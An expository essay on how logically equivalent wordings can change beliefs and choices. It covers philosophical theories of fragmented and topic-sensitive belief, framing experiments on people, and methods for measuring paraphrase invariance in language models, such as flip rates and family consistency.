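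Fragmentation can also explain failures to draw conclusions. In an example from Hawke and colleagues, Jones knows that Mary's home is in New York and Fred's is in Boston, and also knows which of the two cities is further north, but hasn't realised that Mary would travel north to visit Fred. If Jones holds these facts in different fragments, no single fragment rules out the worlds where Mary travels south to visit Fred.

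Dividing beliefs into fragments doesn't by itself allow a person to know one sentence but not an equivalent one. Suppose a person knows A if, in at least one fragment, A is true at every open world. If B is equivalent to A, then B is true at every open world in the same fragment, so the person knows B too. This is why Hawke and colleagues combine fragments with topics.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo make fragments more powerful by tying each one to the circumstances in which a person uses it. As Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access*, we can't explain what people do just by listing the information they have, because we also need to know when they can get at it. A bank manager may be able to open a safe by turning the dials, for example, but be unable to tell someone the combination over the phone. On this approach, we should drop the question of what a person believes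 full stop, and ask what they believe under a given condition:

Under condition c, the agent believes A if and only if A is true at every world left open by the information available to the agent under c.

Suppose that asking whether Smith and Jones are both on time reminds someone of a message saying that they aren't. This leaves open three of the four possible worlds, so the person believes that they aren't both on time. Asking whether Smith is late or Jones is late doesn't remind the person of the message, so all four worlds remain open and they have no settled view. The claims "Smith and Jones aren't both on time" and "Smith is late or Jones is late" are equivalent, so the person believes both when they remember the message and neither when they don't. But only the first question reminds them of it, so an observer who asks both will get different answers.

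Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, extend this to degrees of confidence by giving the agent a separate probability function for each condition in which it makes a choice. If the four worlds in the example are equally likely when the person has forgotten the message, the probability that somebody is late goes from 1 under the first condition to 0.75 under the second. Elga and Rayo also assume that as the agent's attention shifts, new batches of "obvious" logical information become available. An agent who attends to both questions together might then notice that they are equivalent, even if it answered them differently when they came up separately. (Whether language models have beliefs in fragments like these is a separate question.)

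Noticing the equivalence doesn't settle which answer the agent will keep. Hawke and colleagues describe a case in which Mary knows, from careful checking, that there is no mistake in her tax return. In another frame of mind, she knows that her reliable accountant has reported one. When she puts the two together, she sensibly suspends judgment about the return, and so no longer knows that it is free of mistakes, even though it is.

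Robert Stalnaker combined fragmentation with the idea that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth are really ignorant of what a sentence means. On this view, every necessary truth has the same content, the set of all possible worlds, which is trivial to believe. But people may not realise that a particular complicated sentence expresses that content. When two people discover that their sentences are equivalent, they learn something about language.

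This is plausible for a beginner in logic who knows that roses are red and violets are blue but isn't sure whether to accept "If roses are not red, then violets are blue", where "if" has its logic-textbook meaning. When a teacher explains the sentence, the beginner learns how "if" and "not" work but learns nothing new about roses or violets.

Stalnaker's account is much less plausible for Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who wonders whether the conjecture is true knows what "even", "sum" and "prime" mean, and understands the sentence as well as anyone. The mathematician doubts whether what the sentence states is true. Stalnaker's account works in general only if every case of ignorance about a necessary truth is ignorance of meaning, and this one doesn't seem to be.

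Jago makes a related objection to Lewis. If failures of logic always come from leaving premises in separate fragments, a person who brings all the premises together should at once believe everything that follows from them. But people can often bring three premises together easily and still struggle to see that some remote conclusion follows. A chess player can have the rules and the position in mind at the same time and still miss a checkmate.

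### How fine the distinctions should be

Each of these devices makes finer distinctions than possible worlds do, but logicians disagree about how fine the distinctions should be, which is known as the problem of granularity. If they are too coarse, the model implies that people know all of mathematics. If they are so fine that every difference in wording makes a difference in content, then "It's windy and rainy today" and "It's rainy and windy today" differ in content. But the two surely mean the same thing, and someone who believed one and denied the other would puzzle us.

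The right answer may depend on whether we are describing what people say or how their minds work. If Mary says that it is windy and rainy, part of what she says is that it is windy. But a tired or distracted person might believe that it is windy and rainy without concluding that it is windy, so a realistic psychology may need distinctions that an account of what people say should leave out.

There may also be no single scale from coarse to fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example, adapted from Levin Hornischer, compares "Lois Lane knows that ..." with "... because Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum". Lois knows that Clark Kent is in New York but not that Superman is, though they are the same man. "Because" doesn't separate these two claims, since if Clark is in New York because he loves the museum, so is Superman. It does separate "Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum" from the claim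 that this sentence is true. The sentence is true because Clark loves the museum, but he doesn't love the museum because he loves the museum. Lois, who understands how truth works, knows either of these claims if she knows the other. So knowledge is finer than "because" for the first pair of claims and coarser for the second.

Cresswell himself later argued against hyperintensional content in general. Suppose C and D are different contents that are true at the same worlds. The negation of C is the content that is true exactly when C is false, and likewise for D. These negations seem to be the same content. Negating that content should give back both C and D, so C and D must be the same. The topic theory can avoid this conclusion because it divides a content into truth conditions and a topic. Negation reverses the truth conditions but keeps the topic, so if C and D have different topics, their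 negations do too.

Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophers who distinguish between logically equivalent claims are fitting their theories to errors of judgment. Berto disputes this in *Hyperintensionality and Overfitting*.

### Which rewrites can change a belief

The table shows whether each device lets a thinker believe one version of a sentence without believing the other. The entries for fragments follow Elga and Rayo's approach, in which belief depends on the condition that elicits it. "If" here is the material conditional of classical logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

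| Rewrite | Impossible worlds | Awareness sets | Topics | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" to "B and A" | Yes | Yes | No | Between conditions |
| "A" to "not not A" | Yes | Yes | No | Between conditions |
| "Not both A and B" to "not A or not B" (De Morgan) | Yes | Yes | No | Between conditions |
| "If A then B" to "if not B then not A" (contraposition) | Yes | Yes | No | Between conditions |
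| "A" to "A and (B or not B)" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if B adds a topic | Between conditions |
| 90% survival to 10% mortality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Between conditions |

The first two columns are the same in every row because unrestricted models with impossible worlds or awareness sets can represent a thinker who accepts one sentence but not another, whichever two sentences are chosen. In models with fragments, any rewrite can change an answer, provided that the two wordings bring different information to mind. Only in models with topics can some of the rewrites change an answer while others cannot.

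We can derive the topic column from the clause for active belief. "Not", "and" and "or" add no topic, so the topic of a sentence is just the combined topic of the basic sentences in it. The material conditional "if A then B" is shorthand for "not both A and not-B", so it adds no topic either. Now take any two logically equivalent sentences that contain the same basic sentences:

1. They are logically equivalent, so they are true at the same worlds, and the active cell leaves open a world where one is false only if the other is false there too.
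2. They contain the same basic sentences, so they have the same topic, and the topic of the cell includes both or neither.
3. So the agent actively believes both or neither.

The first four rewrites in the table meet these conditions. Hawke and colleagues list double negation and De Morgan's laws among the valid principles of their logic of knowledge, and contraposition follows in the same way.

Adding "B or not B" is different, because it can introduce a new basic sentence. Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt the example of William III, who could know that England could avoid war with France. If we add "and either England could avoid nuclear war with France or it couldn't", the sentence now involves nuclear war, which he had never thought of. A modern historian who already has nuclear war in mind must believe the longer sentence if they believe the shorter one.

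A change of topic can therefore explain why a physician accepts the survival sentence without accepting the mortality sentence, but it can't explain why anyone would accept "A" and not "not not A". A thinker could still switch to a different memory cell between "A" and "not not A", but because both have the same topic, we would have to look for the cause in the wording. Berto and Özgün accept that word order and emphasis can influence people, and that theories based on sentences may handle such cases better. For example, a shopper who stops at the first acceptable item in search results may buy something different if the same items appear in another order.

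The result holds for sentences of any length, which makes it implausible as a description of real people. On Hawke and colleagues' theory, someone who knows that roses are red also knows the sentence that puts a thousand "nots" in front of it. Hawke and colleagues defend this by borrowing Stalnaker's idea that a person who hesitates over the long sentence has trouble reading it, but isn't missing any fact about roses. This defense is reasonable if we want to know what the person believes about roses. It doesn't make the person's answer any more reliable, because someone who misreads a question will often answer it wrongly.

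Rossi and Rosenkranz, in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, describe the thinkers in these theories as limited in the topics they can grasp but unlimited in their logical skill. Some other theories make the opposite simplification, letting thinkers grasp any topic but limiting their logical skill. Rossi and Rosenkranz think logicians should ultimately aim for a theory with both limits, since real thinkers have both.

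They also argue that the topic theory implies that people know more mathematics than they do. A trefoil knot is a knot with three loops, and every trefoil knot is chiral, meaning that no amount of moving and turning will make it match its mirror image. So "This is a trefoil knot or it is chiral" is true at the same worlds as "This is chiral". The longer sentence is also partly about chirality, so on the topic theory anyone who knows the longer sentence knows the shorter one. But a person might learn the longer sentence from a friend and understand every word without knowing that trefoil knots are chiral.

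Goldbach's conjecture raises the same problem. If it is true, then it is true at every possible world, and it has the same topic as "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it isn't". Anyone who knows this platitude would therefore know the conjecture. Hawke and colleagues accept that this is wrong, and suggest adding worlds where mathematics fails but logic still holds. The conjecture would be false at some of these worlds, while the platitude would be true at all of them. The result about double negation, De Morgan and contraposition would still hold, because logically equivalent sentences would still be true at the same worlds.

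A variant is harder to handle. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic. Someone who knows the axioms and the platitude would then know the conjecture. To prevent this, we would need worlds where the axioms are true but one of their logical consequences is false. Hawke and colleagues are reluctant to go that far, because it would lead back to worlds where anything can be true. They suggest instead that a person may know the axioms in one frame of mind and the platitude in another, even when we would ordinarily say they know both. Rossi and Rosenkranz argue that a version of their own problem survives the addition of impossible worlds.

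The survival case also depends on how we divide up topics. "10% of patients do not survive the first month" gives the same rate as the mortality sentence. If "not" adds no topic even inside a phrase like this one, the new sentence is about survival. A physician who is thinking about survival and accepts the 90% sentence would then have to accept the new one too, even if in practice it brings death to mind just as "mortality" does. Berto and Özgün's three constraints don't determine what the new sentence is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar criticism, that the theory doesn't tell us when two basic sentences have the same topic. Anyone who wants to excuse a changed answer by a change of topic has to judge case by case whether the topic changed.

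## When a change of wording justifies a change of judgment

A change of topic may explain why a physician accepts a treatment described by its survival rate and balks at the same treatment described by its mortality rate, but it doesn't show that the physician is right. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether wording should ever change a judgment, and much of the argument concerns one experiment.

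### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
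| Saved | A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | B: a 1/3 chance of saving all 600, and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Die | C: 400 people will die (22%) | D: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die, and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will (78%) |

With 600 people at risk, A and C seem to describe the same program, and so do B and D. Each participant saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants (72 minus 22 percentage points) would take the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

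A reasonable person could choose either program, since both save 200 people on average. The case for calling the shift in participants' choices irrational is that the decision should depend on how many people live and how likely that is, and the wording changes neither. A health minister who chose as the participants did would decide whether to gamble with 600 lives based on how the briefing was worded.

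People also struggle to defend the reversal. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people confronted with their conflicting answers were typically puzzled. Even after rereading the problem, they wanted the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted their answers to agree.

### What a speaker's wording reveals

One defence of sensitivity to wording, which Sher and McKenzie make in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, is that a speaker's choice of words can be useful evidence. Even if A and B are logically equivalent, "the speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B", and people in framing experiments know A only because somebody said it. Sher and McKenzie conclude that two descriptions must lead to the same decision only if they are "information equivalent", meaning that the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision.

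In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested what speakers reveal through their choice of words, using a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. According to the blog post *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88% of people called the cup half full when it had previously been empty. When it had previously been full, only 31% did, and the other 69% called it half empty.

Listeners pick up on this habit. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass and an empty glass and asked them to pour water from one into the other, then put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to put down the glass that had started full. Follow-up questionnaires showed that they didn't realise the experiment was about how they interpreted the phrase.

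We can use the 2003 percentages to work out how much a listener should learn. Suppose that the listener thinks the cup is equally likely to have been full or empty before. By Bayes' theorem,

P(full before | "half empty") = (0.5 × 0.69) / (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.85

P(full before | "half full") = (0.5 × 0.31) / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.88) ≈ 0.26

The listener's best estimate of how much was in the cup before is therefore about 3.4 ounces after hearing "half empty" and about 1 ounce after hearing "half full", and it would be a mistake to ignore this evidence. But the cup contains 2 ounces now under either description, so a listener who trusts the speaker has no reason to change their answer about the present level when the wording changes.

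Speakers seem to mention whatever is more plentiful than they expected. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people rolled a die six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. If doctors talk the same way, then "20% mortality" suggests that 20% is high for this kind of treatment. A patient who doesn't know the usual rate has some reason to be less keen on the treatment than one who hears "80% survival".

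This defence applies only when listeners can learn something from the wording. A patient who already knows the usual mortality rate learns nothing from the doctor's choice of words. The defence also requires a cooperative speaker. When Leong (2018) had speakers and listeners compete, speakers' wording no longer carried this information, and listeners stopped drawing conclusions from it.

Even a sound inference about the speaker may be a poor guide to the facts. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the groups are equal, but its grammar treats boys as the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 people read a report of research that found equal performance. The report used sentences of this kind, with either boys or girls as the standard. When asked afterwards which gender was naturally more skilled, participants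 who were better at detecting what such sentences imply were more likely to pick the group that the grammar treated as the standard. They had understood what the writer's phrasing implied, but the findings in the report didn't support it.

It is also unclear whether the defence covers the disease problem, as Sher and McKenzie acknowledge. In a preliminary experiment, they gave people a full description of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who initially considered both preferences equally likely should therefore think there is a 63% chance that the speaker prefers the sure option after hearing "saved", and a 27% chance after hearing "die".

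The speaker's wording is evidence of the speaker's preference, but it isn't obvious why the committee should follow that preference. Readers of the disease problem are told to treat the estimates as exact, so the preference adds little unless the speaker has better judgment about risk. The experiment also differed from the original problem in that most speakers used both "saved" and "die" to describe the gamble.

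### Sentences that people don't hear as equivalent

Another defence is that the participants in the disease experiment weren't answering equivalent questions. Numbers in ordinary speech are often minimums. Someone who says that a job requires two years of experience doesn't mean to exclude people with three. If we read the disease problem this way, "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will live, while "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will die, so at most 200 will live.

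The usual choices make sense if a reader takes each number as a minimum. Suppose the reader expects the true figure to be 50 higher. Program A then saves 250 people, which is better than the gamble's average of 200, and program C saves only 150, which is worse. A reader who wants to save as many people as possible should choose A over B, and D over C.

David Mandel tested this explanation in 2014. The framing effect vanished when he stated that the numbers were exact, and most people who read the standard version took them as minimums. But in 2016, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin used instructions, examples and quizzes to teach participants that saving 200 of the 600 meant that 400 would die. Participants who understood this still showed robust framing effects. So the ambiguity probably contributes to the effect but is unlikely to explain all of it.

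If the ambiguity explains someone's answers, that person was answering two different questions, and clearer wording should make the answers agree. A tester could write "exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die" in both versions and change only which half comes first.

### Two descriptions of one act

In 2022, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez made the bolder claim that a person can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same outcome. He did not intend this argument to defend choices like those in the disease problem, where people usually fail to notice the equivalence.

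In Aeschylus, Agamemnon's fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez defends these preferences on the grounds that we prefer things for reasons, and each description draws attention to some reasons and away from others. Agamemnon would miss something if he saw the act only as obedience or only as murder. A person who takes a complicated situation seriously may therefore have preferences that no single ranking of the options can express.

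Bermúdez also applies the idea to self-control. At the moment of temptation, someone may prefer an extra hour in bed to the long-term benefits of exercise. But the same person may prefer having resisted temptation to the extra hour. Thinking of exercise as resisting temptation can get them out of bed, and that doesn't seem irrational.

Some philosophers and psychologists who commented on the argument say instead that such people have incomplete preferences. On this view, Agamemnon has strong reasons on both sides and hasn't settled which option is better. He doesn't rank the same act both above and below the alternative. Another commentator objects that defining an agent's preferences over described outcomes isn't enough to make the agent rational. Agamemnon has to kill Iphigenia or spare her, and he can't decide which to do using preferences that reverse with the description.

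The self-control example has a simpler explanation. Bermúdez suggests that people may value resisting temptation as a virtue, or as a sign that they will resist again. Both are benefits of getting up that the description "the long-term benefits of exercise" leaves out. Someone who lists all the benefits can rank the two options once and keep that ranking under any description.

These replies seem right about choices, although Bermúdez argues persuasively that it can be rational to feel torn. The examples also provide little evidence about logically equivalent questions. "Agamemnon follows Artemis's will" and "Agamemnon kills his daughter" describe the same act only because of what Artemis demanded, so they aren't logically equivalent.

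### Fine and Williamson on meaning

The philosophers Kit Fine and Timothy Williamson debated a closer case at the Oxford Socratic Society in March 2026. In the transcript, *Hyperintensionality: For or Against?* (2026), Fine gives the example of Johnny, who likes ice cream and chocolate. "Johnny is having ice cream" (P) is logically equivalent to "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" (P, or P and Q), because both are true if he is having ice cream and false if he isn't.

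Fine thinks that they still differ in meaning, because only one fact could make the first sentence true, while either of two facts could make the second true. The difference matters when we talk about permission. Suppose that Fine tells Johnny, "You may have ice cream." Johnny reasons as follows:

1. Having ice cream is equivalent to having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate.
2. So he may have ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate.
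3. Someone who may do X or Y may do either.
4. So he may have ice cream and chocolate.

The same reasoning would let Johnny have anything at all with his ice cream. Fine blocks this reasoning at step 2 by denying that we can swap equivalent sentences inside "you may", but admits there are arguments on the other side.

Williamson distrusts the intuitions behind such examples. "Furze" and "gorse" are synonyms for the same plant, so "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" means the same as "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze." If one is true, so is the other. Yet the first sounds like a good explanation and the second sounds like a bad one.

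Williamson's explanation is that we judge "A because B" with a rule of thumb, by asking whether B would be a helpful answer to "Why A?" We can learn something from "furze is gorse" but not from "furze is furze". Because the rule responds to how informative the words are, it can make us see a difference in truth where only the vocabulary differs. Williamson thinks philosophers make a similar mistake when they treat "Mary is guilty or not guilty" and "John is guilty or not guilty" as different propositions because they are about different people. If Williamson is right, the topic theories of belief treat a feature of how we talk as part of what we believe.

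Fine accepts that "furze" and "gorse" have the same meaning, but replies that pairs of words can differ in ways that single words don't. The meaning of "furze" requires that two uses of it pick out the same plant, and no such requirement connects "furze" with "gorse". Fine is also willing to give up the example, since the difference between the two explanations disappears if we ask of the plant itself whether it is as prickly as itself because it is identical to itself. Fine argues that we can't dismiss the ice cream example this way, because its two sentences are connected to different facts and not just to different words.

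Williamson answers that the idea that facts make sentences true works well for "or" and "and" but not in general. It is hard to say what makes it true that there are no dragons, except that there are no dragons. In the second part of the debate, he traces the disagreement to method. When an intuition seems to refute a simple theory that has worked well, he is inclined to doubt the intuition, and he thinks Fine is more willing to complicate the theory.

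The debate doesn't affect how a judge should answer plain questions about what is true. Fine and Williamson agree that "P" and "P, or P and Q" are true in the same circumstances, so a judge who says that Johnny is having ice cream shouldn't deny that he is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate. They disagree about whether swapping one such sentence for the other inside a larger sentence can change whether the larger one is true. For questions about what someone may do, or why something happened, a tester therefore shouldn't assume that swapping in an equivalent phrase preserves the answer.

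### Framing effects in language models

Language models learn from text by people who choose their words for reasons, so when a model's judgment changes with the wording, it might be responding to information the wording conveys. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether this is so. *Framing Matters* (2026) points out that research on models tends to conflate framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts, which makes many results hard to interpret.

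*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) comes closer by giving seven models the same probability as a gain or as a loss in requests for high-stakes advice. The category of recommendation changed in 32.41% of 6,644 cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Models also rated the risk as higher under the loss wording. We would expect this if models inferred that a speaker who mentions failures thinks they are common, but also if negative words simply made models more negative. Restating the probability in a standard form cut the rate of change from 34.20% to 6.68%, which fits both explanations because the standard form removes both the hint and the negative words.

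Sensitivity to wording looks more like a mistake when the wording can reveal little. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. Wording the choices as gains or losses made little difference to reasoning models, but it affected conversational models more than it affected the 360 people in the study. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 showed framing effects in scenarios written in words, even though they could do the arithmetic that shows the options are equal in value. When the problem was purely mathematical, they were indifferent between the options in every trial.

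*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested whether wording matters less when models can read more about the options. The study used versions of the disease problem and three similar scenarios with six older models, all answering without written reasoning. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. They could then read up to four cards about the options, some describing what each option would save and others what it would lose. With four cards, the gap for GPT-4.1 fell from 62 points to 4, but the gap for GPT-4o-mini rose from 60 to 66. The decrease is hard to interpret because most of the cards counted against the gamble, which pushed models towards the safe option under either wording.

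Much of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the sentence "400 people will die for certain". Chandramouli and Gernand note that this wording may not read as the exact complement of a sentence about 200 people being saved. The scenario also closely resembles the 1981 problem, so the models may have repeated a pattern from their training data.

Wording can also carry information about other people's choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote. Individual and group interests conflicted in the vote, and the result depended on a threshold. The cooperative option received 4.3% of votes under one description and 68.8% under the other. If all the voters read the same description, a cooperative wording may be a reason to expect others to cooperate, and therefore to join them. A model that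 reasoned this way would be responding sensibly to the wording, but we can't tell from the percentages alone whether any model did.

A more direct test would keep the wording the same but change what it reveals. For example, a tester could tell the model that a coin toss decided whether it would read about survival or mortality, or could state the usual rate for similar treatments. If a framing effect comes from information about the speaker or the usual rate, these additions should shrink it.

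### A side-by-side test

These arguments suggest a test for both people and models. A difference in judgment is defensible if the judge, shown both wordings side by side, can name what it learned from the change in wording and still endorses judging the two differently. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman's careful version of invariance, this test lets the judge recognise that two sentences are equivalent and still defend different judgments by citing something that the choice of wording revealed.

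The listener in the cup experiment passes by saying that "half empty" suggested the cup used to be full. A participant in the disease experiment who read the numbers as minimums also passes, although the tester will then want to reword the problem. The puzzled participants whom Kahneman and Tversky described in 1984 fail, because they were still inclined to give both answers but wanted the answers to agree. Agamemnon can name what each description highlights. But once he considers both descriptions together, all his reasons bear on the same act, and he can't endorse both doing it and not doing it.

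The judge has to endorse the difference as well as explain it, because people sometimes notice a hint and reject it. In Holmes and colleagues' experiment, some participants cited the sentences comparing girls and boys as an influence on their judgment. Among these participants, changing the order of the groups raised the share who said that boys were naturally better from 29% to 51%, while among the rest it raised the share from 35% to 77%. In a second experiment, which included groups with no stereotype about math, participants who cited the sentences showed a smaller effect only when there was a stereotype to discount.

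The main weakness of the test is that a model that writes fluent explanations may produce a reason for treating any two sentences differently, whether or not that reason influenced its original answers. The tester can check by adding the supposed information to both versions. Suppose the model's explanation is that "half empty" implies the cup used to be full. The tester can state in both versions that the cup used to be full, and ask again in separate contexts. If the answers still differ, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

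The tester should also collect the original answers before showing the two wordings together. Even then, a judge can pass the test and be wrong. Suppose someone's friend calls every glass "half empty". A listener who infers from this that the glass used to be fuller will be wrong if it has just been filled halfway, even though the inference would be reasonable with other speakers.

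## How invariance is measured, and what paraphrase tests show

Most tests of invariance use paraphrases that should carry no new information, because a tester who asks a model thousands of questions can't debate every change of wording. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 kinds of fact, and found that the language models of the time often gave different answers to paraphrases of the same query. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points.

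### Making and checking the rewrites

Writing paraphrases by hand is slow, so testers usually have a language model write them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question, sometimes asking for a different sentence structure and sometimes a different tone. They discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because a near copy is a weak test.

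They then checked the meaning in two ways. A language model judged whether each version asked for exactly the same information as the original. An entailment model, a smaller program trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, also had to find that the version and the original followed from each other. People who compared about 1,250 pairs agreed with these checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This agreement is high, but if a model changed its answer on only 5% of paraphrases, faulty paraphrases could account for much of the change.

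Mathematics allows a stricter check on the original questions. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) took 103 theorems from a library written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The theorems are certainly true, so a model should answer TRUE to every accurate rewording. GPT-4o reworded them in set ways, such as replacing a term with its definition. Lean checked only the theorems, so Thomas and Thomas relied on algebra software, templates and experts for the English rewordings.

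Some of GPT-4o's rewordings were wrong. One theorem states that if a number divides each of two others, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o wrote that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. The test would have marked models wrong for correctly answering FALSE. Annotators examined 15 rewordings that changed a logical connective and found this kind of error in 7 of them.

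Thomas and Thomas propose a cheap way to find such errors. They flag a rewording if at least six of nine models answer the original correctly but the rewording incorrectly. A four-model version flagged 4 of the 129 problems in MathCheck, an existing benchmark of reworded math problems. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to last.

The method can miss errors. Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck problems and found four more faulty ones, which the models had still answered as expected. One changed "four times as old" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old. The method may also discard sound paraphrases that most models get wrong, and so make the models look more invariant than they are.

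### Scoring the answers

An original question and its rewrites form a family. Once the tester has marked the answers, several measures are available:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the result on the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings.
- The flip rate starts from the questions that a model gets right in the original wording, and is the share of these that it gets wrong after rewording. Faghih and colleagues count a flip when the majority result is wrong. Thomas and Thomas count one when any rewording gets a wrong answer, so their rate tends to rise as they add rewordings.
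- Any-wording accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording.
- Family consistency is the share that it gets right in every wording.

The difference between any-wording accuracy (the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording) and family consistency (the share it answers correctly in every wording) shows how much its accuracy depends on phrasing. Suppose one model answers eight out of ten questions correctly in all five wordings and always fails the other two. Another answers every question correctly in exactly four of its five wordings. Both have an average accuracy of 80%. The first model also scores 80% on both measures, while the second scores 100% on any-wording accuracy and 0% on family consistency.

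These figures are hard to compare because families often differ in size, and a larger family gives the model more chances to fail. A follow-up by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, solves this by estimating the result for a fixed number of wordings, k. If a model is right on c of a question's m wordings, the chance that it is right on all k wordings drawn from that set is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from c. For a model that is right on seven of eight wordings, the chance that it is right on all five drawn is 21/56, or 37.5%. The shortcut of raising 7/8 to the fifth power gives 51%, and it is too high on average.

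These measures assume one answer per wording, but sampled answers also vary by chance. A tester can ask the question n times in each wording and compare the averages, x̄ and ȳ, which for yes/no questions are the shares of Yes answers. On average, (x̄ − ȳ)² overestimates the squared difference between the model's true averages, because two sample averages usually differ a little even when the true averages are equal.

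We can calculate the excess. The average of any squared random quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Here the quantity is x̄ − ȳ, and since the samples are independent, its variance is the sum of the two answer variances divided by n. Therefore

average of (x̄ − ȳ)² = (μₓ − μᵧ)² + (σₓ² + σᵧ²)/n,

where μₓ and μᵧ are the true averages and σₓ² and σᵧ² are the true variances. The tester doesn't know the true variances, but can estimate them with the sample variances sₓ² and sᵧ². Subtracting these gives an unbiased estimate:

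(x̄ − ȳ)² − (sₓ² + sᵧ²)/n.

For example, suppose a model says Yes half the time to both wordings, so each variance is 0.25. With ten samples per wording, the naive estimate averages 0.05, the same as a real difference of 22 percentage points would give. The corrected estimate averages zero. It will sometimes be negative for a single pair, and the tester should keep the negative values when averaging over many pairs, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back. With 200 samples per wording, as in the Ajay River example, the correction only reduces the estimate from 0.384 to 0.383.

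Testers use the squared difference because the plain difference |μₓ − μᵧ| has no unbiased estimate for yes/no answers. With a fixed number of samples, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in the two Yes rates, and |μₓ − μᵧ| isn't one. For numerical ratings, the tester should also divide the estimated squared difference by the variance of the model's ratings across different questions. Otherwise, a model could look more invariant just because its ratings all fall in a narrow range.

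### How errors compound

Family consistency can be low even when a model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly in each of five wordings. If its errors are independent, it will get all five wordings right for 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of questions. If the errors all fall on the same questions, the figure is 97%. The lowest possible figure is 85%, when the model never misses the same question in more than one wording.

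Compounding also magnifies differences between models. If another model is right 90% of the time on each wording, and its errors are independent, its family consistency is 59%. A 7-point gap in accuracy becomes a 27-point gap in family consistency.

This explains most of the gap in family consistency between models in FormInv. On 50 of the theorems, family consistency ranged from 50% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, while average accuracy ranged only from 86.0% to 96.4%. With about six wordings per theorem, independent errors would give Haiku a family consistency of 0.86⁶, or 40%, and DeepSeek 0.964⁶, or 80%. Thomas and Thomas checked this by randomly shuffling each model's right and wrong marks among its answers 10,000 times. The shuffled marks gave a spread of 40.3 points between models, larger than the actual 32-point spread.

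Family consistency averaged about nine points higher in the actual data than in the shuffled data, and the difference was statistically clear for six of the eight models in this analysis. So errors cluster on particular theorems. We would expect this if some theorems are harder than others, and clustering raises the models' consistency, so it isn't evidence that they are sensitive to wording.

For better evidence, Thomas and Thomas looked only at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Haiku did for 41.9%. Compounding still inflates this gap, because each theorem gives a model several chances to fail. If errors were independent across six rewordings, error rates of 0.8% per rewording for DeepSeek and 9% for Haiku would be enough to produce these figures. The difference between those rates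 is still large.

Random sampling doesn't explain Haiku's flips. Thomas and Thomas drew eight answers to each rewording, and 35.4% of the theorems that Haiku could get right had a rewording that it got wrong at least six times out of eight. The other models' rates were between 4% and 18%, too close to rank those models reliably on 50 theorems.

In the abstract of *FormInv* on the conference website, Thomas and Thomas describe this flip rate as "largely orthogonal to accuracy". They were right to drop the phrase from the full paper, because more accurate models tend to flip less (the correlation between flip rate and accuracy on the original wordings is −0.57).

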